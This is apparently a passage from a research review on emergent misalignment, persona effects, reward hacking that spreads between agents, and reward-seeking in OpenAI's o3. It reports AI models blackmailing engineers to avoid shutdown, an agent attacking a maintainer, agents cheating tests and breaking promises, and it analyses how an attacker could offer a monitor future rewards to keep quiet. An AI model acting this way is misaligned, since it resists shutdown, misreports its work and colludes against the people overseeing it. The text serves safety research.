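The models that chose the aligned description also tended not to recognise their most harmful answers as their own. The one trained on insecure code recognised 97 per cent of its fairly harmless answers, but only 14 per cent of its most harmful ones. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that some training data strengthens harmful traits without changing how the model describes itself. A deceptive villain would also deny being a villain, so these tests can't rule out a single scheming character. But the simplest reading is that training changed only some parts of the Assistant's character.

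A rival explanation of emergent misalignment doesn't involve an evil persona. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how similar each model's internal representations of 822 test prompts were to those of the harmful training data before fine-tuning. The less similar a prompt was, the less harmful the answer tended to be after fine-tuning. The average correlation was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset (−1 would be a perfect reverse ranking). When four models were simply told to be evil, the average correlation was close to zero, so Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment isn't a general switch to an evil persona.

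The four models varied a lot around that average. In Olmo 3.1, the evil prompt produced a correlation of −0.66, about the same as fine-tuning. Another of their results is stronger. They found an internal direction that seemed to carry misalignment in a model trained on insecure code, and removed it from a version trained on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from 4.5 to 15.3 per cent. Removing the medical version's own direction cut them to 1.3 per cent. If both datasets had strengthened the same villain, removing either direction should have reduced the misaligned answers.

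Yet training may have given the Assistant a character that appears in some settings and not others. Dubiński and colleagues found this when they trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 per cent of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent when they asked it to put its answers in a Python template like those in the training data.

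*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) argues that harmful behaviour spreads beyond the training topic because general harmfulness is easier to learn. A network can learn to be harmful only on that topic, but general harmfulness fits the data better and is more robust to disturbances. This explanation can be compatible with the persona selection model. General harmfulness could be easy to learn because pretraining has already taught the model to represent people who behave badly in many ways.

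### Roles and the software around them

A prompt can give a model a character's long-term goal in a few words. In another example from Marks and colleagues, experimenters asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants and wrote the start of its private reasoning, which included a remark about not revealing its secret goal. The model completed the remark with "making paperclips", planned to hide this, and then gave a harmless answer. Making endless paperclips is a stock goal in stories about AI takeovers, and Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that Claude's training would have rewarded it. The model seems to have picked a goal that would suit an AI with a secret.

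Roles can also lead to harmful actions in longer tasks. In fictional workplace tests, Claude 4 and other models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think that Claude took the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in one to do. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. It still misbehaved fairly often under its own name, so detachment from its usual character only partly explains the behaviour.

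Software around a model can turn a simulated character's words into actions. Developers can turn a base model into a rough assistant without further training by having it continue a transcript in which an assistant is helpful. A program that runs the commands this simulated assistant writes turns the predictor into an agent, and a scaffold could do the same with the Scientist AI Predictor. If the program also stores notes from one day to the next, the system could pursue a goal for years even though each prediction covers only a single word.

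This route needs little experimental proof because agent programs already work this way. Anthropic (2026) cites a case in which a volunteer maintaining a software library rejected an autonomous agent's proposed change. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. The case shows how a program can turn hostile text into a hostile act, but not where the hostility came from.

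### When agents copy a cheat

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how behaviour spreads between agents whose weights never change. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the tests and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete. Seventeen experiments included 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

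When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. The effect differed between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

An agent that copies a cheat might have adopted the cheater's goal, or only its idea of what is allowed. Several results favour the second explanation:

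- One sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat, against 4 of 68 agents with an empty record and no such sentence. There was no cheater whose goal they could adopt.
- Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent, though the cheat itself was the same.
- After an honest teammate's warning, 82 per cent of agents still copied an accepted cheat, but only 20 per cent copied the same cheat without a label.

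The agents also already had a reason to want their code accepted, so the cheater gave them no new goal. The record added apparent permission and a working method. The method mattered too, since 34 per cent of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had examined the cheat and rejected it in 171 of 172 cases.

A goal should also persist when the task changes. In the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had started with an empty record. But the agents could still read the earlier cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. In networks of 256 agents, where no submission carried a label, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

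Vaid's results are therefore good evidence that the agents copied a norm, but weak evidence that they copied a goal. A better test for goals would give the teammate an aim that the other agents didn't share, such as saving computing time for a later project. If the agents adopted that aim, they should find their own ways to pursue it on new tasks, even when this lowers their scores.

### Traits and long-term goals

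None of these experiments shows a model acquiring a long-term goal from a character it represents. Training changed something closer to a trait, a tendency to give cruel, deceptive or domineering answers. A model with a goal would also choose different means in different situations to reach the same result.

The usual tests can hardly distinguish a model that simulates a character with long-term goals from one that pursues such goals itself. They ask short questions, such as what the model would wish for, and score one reply at a time. A model that wishes for world domination may only be simulating a villain, and the tests don't give it years to act on the wish. Many of the features that Vetter and colleagues found concern power and control, so the trait itself may be a desire for power. But the misaligned answers were inconsistent. Every model that Weckauff and colleagues tested gave harmful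 answers to more questions in ten attempts than in one, and a request for a Python template made a large difference in Dubiński and colleagues' experiment. If a model were working steadily towards a distant outcome, its answers should depend less on such details, unless it was hiding its aim.

The blackmail tests come closer to showing a long-term goal, because the model took several steps to avoid shutdown, which can serve later goals. But the prompt supplied the situation and often a strong goal. The tests show that a model will act on a role's goal, but not that it keeps the goal when the role ends.

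A trait alone could still cause long-term danger. A power-hungry Assistant could form the same ambition anew in each conversation, like the agent in Hedden's account that wants the same thing at every moment. If external software gave it a memory, it could then continue its earlier plans, even though training had never stored a plan in its weights.

### Training on better characters

If bad behaviour spreads because of what it suggests about the Assistant, developers can try to change what it suggests. Inoculation prompting does this by adding an instruction to the training prompt that makes the unwanted behaviour acceptable. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) applied this to reward hacking. If the prompt allows hacking the tests, a model that hacks them is following instructions, so training is less likely to make it dishonest elsewhere.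 The method substantially reduced emergent misalignment in Anthropic's training environments.

Dubiński and colleagues found that the bad character may remain available. They trained GPT-4.1 on a small dataset that normally makes it take on Hitler's identity, but added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The trained models almost never claimed to be Hitler without an instruction, but nearly always did when given the same one. They often did so even when told never to adopt an unexpected character, presumably because the wording was similar. In another experiment, training GPT-4.1 on its own answers reduced the problem. Repeating the exact training instruction then produced misaligned answers about 12 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent after training on another model's answers.

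Developers can also give a model better characters to simulate. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on stories about AIs behaving admirably and on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, though the stories weren't about blackmail. Examples of good conduct worked better when they included reasons. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the tests cut misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

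It is unclear how long the effects of such training last. Kutasov and colleagues report that their improvements survived later reinforcement learning. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, had less success with a small Llama model. The model scored 77 per cent on their test after training on documents that linked AI with compassion for animals, against 40 per cent after training on questions and answers, but this advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on synthetic documents doesn't protect a model from the emergent misalignment that reward hacking causes.

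Contextualisation aims to stop the model from adopting any character as its own, whereas training on admirable characters accepts that the model will adopt one and tries to choose a good one. Like the ordinary safety training that Carlsmith describes, training on admirable characters may lengthen the model's objective horizon while making its goals kinder.

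## Models that seek a high grade on the current task

In reinforcement learning, a person or program called a grader scores a model's outputs, and those scores determine how the model's weights change. The grader therefore influences training, unlike most of the characters that a language model simulates. A model that can predict what its grader rewards can use that prediction to score well. It may come to do so even when its users or developers want something else, in which case researchers call it a reward-seeker.

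Among existing frontier models, reward-seekers come closest to having a short-term goal. The grade arrives soon after the work, but to earn it the model has to represent someone else's preferences, as the predictor had to represent the investor's. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the extent to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. This can vary by task, so a model might be a reward-seeker when it writes code but not when it chats.

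The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for signs of scheming. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes a user asking a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should produce an even number and answered 4.

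Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. A model that always skips difficult tests may do so from habit, without thinking about a grader, while a reward-seeker may work honestly for years because it believes its grader rewards honest work.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A reward-seeker and a well-meaning model behave alike as long as graders reward what developers intend. To tell them apart, experimenters have to make the model believe that the grader rewards something other than what the developers intend. They could say this in the prompt, but capable models tend to suspect a test. One model chose the option that users preferred because it thought the graders would reward that choice.

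Højmark and colleagues instead fine-tuned models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, that all treated a false claim as fact. In one set, the claim was that OpenAI's automatic graders favoured list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, over longer for-loops. The documents described what people or graders preferred but never showed an AI acting on those preferences, so a model couldn't simply copy the behaviour.

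Teaching a model one new belief was not enough to show whom it was trying to please. The experimenters had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law required list comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership would want to obey the law, and switched to list comprehensions. A model that learns what its grader likes might similarly infer that users like the same thing.

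The experimenters therefore trained two copies of each model on opposite pairs of beliefs. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. In the other's, the preferences are the other way round. The measure is

grader gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate in the second

If the first copy uses comprehensions 80 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model with only a general tendency to use comprehensions might use them 70 per cent of the time in both copies, for a gap of zero. If the model favoured users over the grader, the gap would be negative.

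To check the method, the experimenters trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly showed whom each version was trying to please. A version that Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards had an average grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. The gap changed much less in Kimi K2.5, a second model that Redwood had trained this way, but Redwood had already judged that it had learned hacking less thoroughly.

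### What happened to o3 during training

The main experiments used several versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap between the grader and other authorities grew during training, though the trend was stronger on some tasks than others. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents instead set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against European law. Training therefore seems to have made the model more responsive to graders in particular rather than to authority in general.

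Comprehensions and loops are harmless, so the experimenters also tried a conflict between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the task without the tool. The figures show how often it broke its promise:

| | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
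| **Early version of o3** | 40% | 24% |
| **Late version of o3** | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. The late version already broke its promise about as often before it read any invented documents as it did in the 87 per cent condition. So the documents made an already dishonest model keep its word when it expected a grade for honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed a similar change between the early and late versions.

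These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but they come from one training run of a model that is now old, without the safety training given to released models. The evidence from newer models is less direct. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, steering against the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, which suggests the model was using information about the grader to score well.

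### What the gap cannot show

A model may want a good grade for its own sake or for a later purpose. A schemer, for example, behaves well in training so that developers won't change its goals. Højmark and colleagues explicitly include both cases in their definition.

This is a serious limitation for judging how far ahead a system's goals reach. A model that wants only a high grade on the current task has a myopic objective, and one that seeks grades to further a plan lasting decades does not, but both could produce the same 87 and 9 per cent. A follow-up could change what the model believes will happen after a good grade. For example, the documents could describe a company that retires its highest-scoring models. A model with later plans would then have a reason to score a little worse, while a model that wanted only the grade would still try to earn it.

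The gap also can't rule out goal leakage. A model is especially likely to adopt its grader's goal, because it gets rewarded whenever the grader is satisfied. After enough training, it might care about finishing tasks whatever the consequences, because its grader always seemed to, and no longer care about the grade itself. Experimenters could test for this by convincing the model that nobody will grade its work. A leaked preference should persist, while a model that only wanted a high grade would have no grade to seek.

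### Whether grade-seeking is a goal or a habit

Some researchers doubt that models want reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner reserves the term "reward optimiser" for an agent that reliably prefers the reward without the task to the task without the reward. If the task is to eat pizza, a reward optimiser would skip the pizza and take the reward. Writing later as TurnTrout, he objected to comparing a model in training with a person who already wants money, because the model doesn't start out wanting reward and reward simply changes it. The model may learn to aim at something more ordinary, such as making the tests pass.

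Alexander Meinke, senior author of the o3 study, makes a different distinction, between a system that has only learned actions that lead to high reward and one that thinks about the grading process and optimises for that. It doesn't matter to him whether the model thinks of reward as the grader's opinion or as a number in computer memory. A model could therefore be a reward-seeker in his sense without being a reward optimiser in Turner's.

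Cheating alone doesn't show that a model seeks a high grade. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* points out that the term covers two things that can occur separately: training that reinforces bad behaviour because a faulty reward scores it highly, and a model that cheats on a task described in its prompt. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) includes figures for a model that hacked a task 80 per cent of the time. Asking it not to cheat made no difference, and asking it not to reward hack brought the rate down to 70 per cent. When it was asked to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended, the rate was 95 per cent. Either a fixed habit or a desire for a high score that outweighed the user's wishes would explain why the requests had so little effect.

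The o3 results are harder to explain as a fixed habit. Ordinary training could not have taught the model to choose double quotation marks only when invented documents describe a grader that favors them. But it might have learned a very general habit of working out the scoring rule and following it. A habit that general differs from a goal only in what the model does when the usual link between the task and the grade breaks. If the model learns that the tests no longer affect its reward, a habit of passing tests should continue, whereas a model that wants reward should put its effort into whatever now earns it.

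Turner's criterion suggests a more direct test. Redwood Research describes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model control over its own training inside an isolated computer system and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. If it did and abandoned its task, that would be strong evidence that it wants reward. A refusal would be harder to interpret because the model might not believe the offer.

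### Reward for an action, an episode or lasting influence

If models pursue high grades, their exact goal matters. Redwood Research calls a model a "fitness-seeker" if it wants success in training or something closely connected to it. Redwood considers such goals plausible because one simple aim works for every task. A schemer must also reason from its long-term goal to the need to do well in training, and training might gradually remove this step because that reasoning never affects the score.

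| What the model wants | Whether developers would notice | Risk that it takes control |
|---|---|---|
| **High reward for the present action** | Probably, at first | Lowest, since a single action rarely achieves enough |
| **High reward for the whole episode** | Probably, at first | Depends on how long it thinks the episode lasts |
| **Lasting influence on how the AI behaves in use** | Probably not, because it would hide | Highest, once it is capable enough |

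When an episode ends in a single reward, a model that seeks reward only for its present action behaves like one that seeks reward for the whole episode. They differ when separate actions earn separate rewards, as in MONA. Redwood thinks the single-action model may be safer because it has less incentive to coordinate its actions in a takeover. An early action could help the model gain control of the reward system later, but by then the model would have no selfish reason to reward the early action. Redwood doesn't put much trust in this protection, because the model would give up almost nothing by rewarding it anyway.

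A model may want reward for the whole episode, meaning all the actions that share a reward. If it gets its reward after an hour of programming, it has little time to seize power. If it regards months of work inside a company as one episode, taking control of the company's computers may be the most reliable way to secure a high score. Such a model is useful for monitoring another copy of itself, because it gains nothing from the copy's success and so should report the copy's misconduct. This monitoring fails when the copy's attacks are too subtle for developers to recognise, because the monitor no longer expects a reward for reporting them.

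An influence-seeker wants its present way of thinking to keep shaping what the AI does after release. It will give up reward now if a high score would expose it. Redwood expects it to care about the period when developers decide what to keep, rather than about decades, so its objective horizon is shorter than a typical schemer's. But a capable influence-seeker still has a motive to take over, because it would have all the influence it wants once developers could no longer replace it.

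Redwood also doubts that any of these goals would stay the same. A reward-seeker deployed in a company may find strong evidence that nobody is giving rewards any more, and it is unclear what it should then want. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) suggests that if even one copy adopted an ambitious long-term goal, it could pass that goal to other copies through shared notes and messages. A model whose goal ends with the current task has much less reason to recruit others, so long-term goals may tend to spread and replace short-term ones.

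### Why removing the visible cases may not help

Some invented numbers show how a test can leave worse problems behind. Suppose that of 100 possible training runs, 60 would produce a model that wants reward for the episode, 10 an influence-seeker and 30 a well-meaning model. An honest test exposes 54 of the 60 reward-seekers and none of the others. If developers discard the models that fail, 46 remain:

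| | Before the test | After the test |
|---|---|---|
| **Well-meaning** | 30% | 65% |
| **Reward-seeker** | 60% | 13% |
| **Influence-seeker** | 10% | 22% |

A model that passes the test is more likely to be well-meaning than one chosen without it, but it is also more than twice as likely to be an influence-seeker. Assuming well-meaning models are harmless, the test increases the overall danger if an influence-seeker is more than four times as dangerous as a reward-seeker.

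That calculation assumes that developers throw away the models that fail. Training them until they pass could be worse, because a reward-seeker might learn only to disbelieve such offers and then pass the test with its goal unchanged. Redwood worries that companies in a race will train models this way. They could avoid this by keeping some tests entirely out of training, but if their methods keep producing bad models, their models will keep failing those tests. The companies would then have to use a model they know is flawed, train against the warning signs, or fall behind.

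### A reward that someone promises to change later

A model that wants only a high grade on its present task might still be recruited for a long-term plan. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research raised this possibility in February 2026 in *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, published that May, gives the basic argument. Whoever ends up controlling the computers could find the records of a model's past actions and raise the rewards for those that helped. This would take very little effort, so a model might expect it even if nobody had ever contacted it to promise it.

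Suppose a model is monitoring another AI and discovers that it is attacking the developers' systems. The developers give a reward of 1 for reporting an attack and 0 for keeping quiet. The model thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the attacker will end up in control, and expects that it would then change the reward for keeping quiet to 100. The attacker would leave the reward for reporting at 1. The expected rewards are

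reporting: 1

keeping quiet: 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 100 = 2

The model therefore keeps quiet. With a promised reward of 100, any chance above 1 per cent is enough. The model only has to believe that the attacker may win and will reward those who kept quiet, even if it doubts that its own silence will decide whether the attack succeeds. Its silence would cause the later payment, so it needs no unusual decision theory. An attacker could also exploit the model's uncertainty about where it is in the sequence of episodes by simulating the same moment many times and rewarding the simulated monitors.

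Whether a model that seeks a high grade on the current task is myopic depends on what "present reward" means. If its objective is the highest score it can get by the end of the episode, a change made years later doesn't matter. If its objective is the highest score that anyone ever records for the episode, events years away can decide whether it succeeds, as they could for the forecaster whose goal was to make an announcement that matched what happened in 2100. Its objective horizon is then long, even though its goal concerns a single task. A discount factor of 0 doesn't shorten this horizon, because a reward altered later still belongs to the present step.

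If nobody revises rewards after an episode ends, ordinary training can't distinguish a model that wants a high score at the end of the episode from one that wants a high score in the final record. If developers do go back and correct old scores, training may favour the second model. Nobody has shown that an existing model responds to such distant incentives. Redwood calls the danger plausible but quite uncertain, and recommends testing whether reward-seeking models consider who might control their rewards in future.

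### Defences against distant incentives

Developers can compete with the attacker's offer. Suppose the monitor believes that if they stay in control, which it thinks is 98 per cent likely, they will later raise the reward for reporting to 100 as well. Reporting is then worth

0.98 × 100 + 0.02 × 1 = 98.02

while keeping quiet is still worth 2. This works only if the model trusts the developers and expects them to win. They could try to give it false confidence in their chances, but Redwood warns that this would probably damage its judgement on other questions, and would consider it mainly for monitors.

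Another approach is to give the model most of what it wants in advance. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares a reward-seeker to a hungry dog, which obeys its trainer only while obeying seems the best way to get food. If the dog finds a spilled bag of food, or the trainer can't see what it is doing, hunger makes it less helpful. A well-fed dog has less reason to look for food elsewhere. In the monitoring example, suppose the model values any reward above 10 no more than 10, and the developers give it 9 for apparent cooperation. The attacker's offer is then worth only 0.02 × 10 = 0.2.

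Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes shaping the desire for reward before reinforcement learning strengthens it. If faulty rewards will produce a bad motive anyway, developers could try to make it a mild one that is easy for them to satisfy and responds only to rewards from the developers. However, teaching a model about such a motive may make it more likely to look for hacks.

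Developers could also train several copies of a model in situations that look identical, with different people choosing the rewards for each copy, and release only the copy whose rewards they chose themselves. The aim is for that copy to learn to follow its developers' incentives and ignore everyone else's. Developers could also check a model's reasoning and internal activity for thoughts about outside rewards, but training against whatever these checks find may teach the model to hide such thoughts. A simpler option would be to delete the records of a monitor's work so that nobody could go back and reward a particular decision, though an attacker could still try to recreate it in a simulation.

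Some of these defences conflict with attempts to get long-term work from short-term models. Redwood suggests developers could reward a forecast about a distant event based on the next forecast in a chain, as in the price contract, or use measurements that arrive long after a task ends. It recommends using such measurements sparingly, partly because a model that learns to care about them may also become easier for outsiders to influence with promises about the future.
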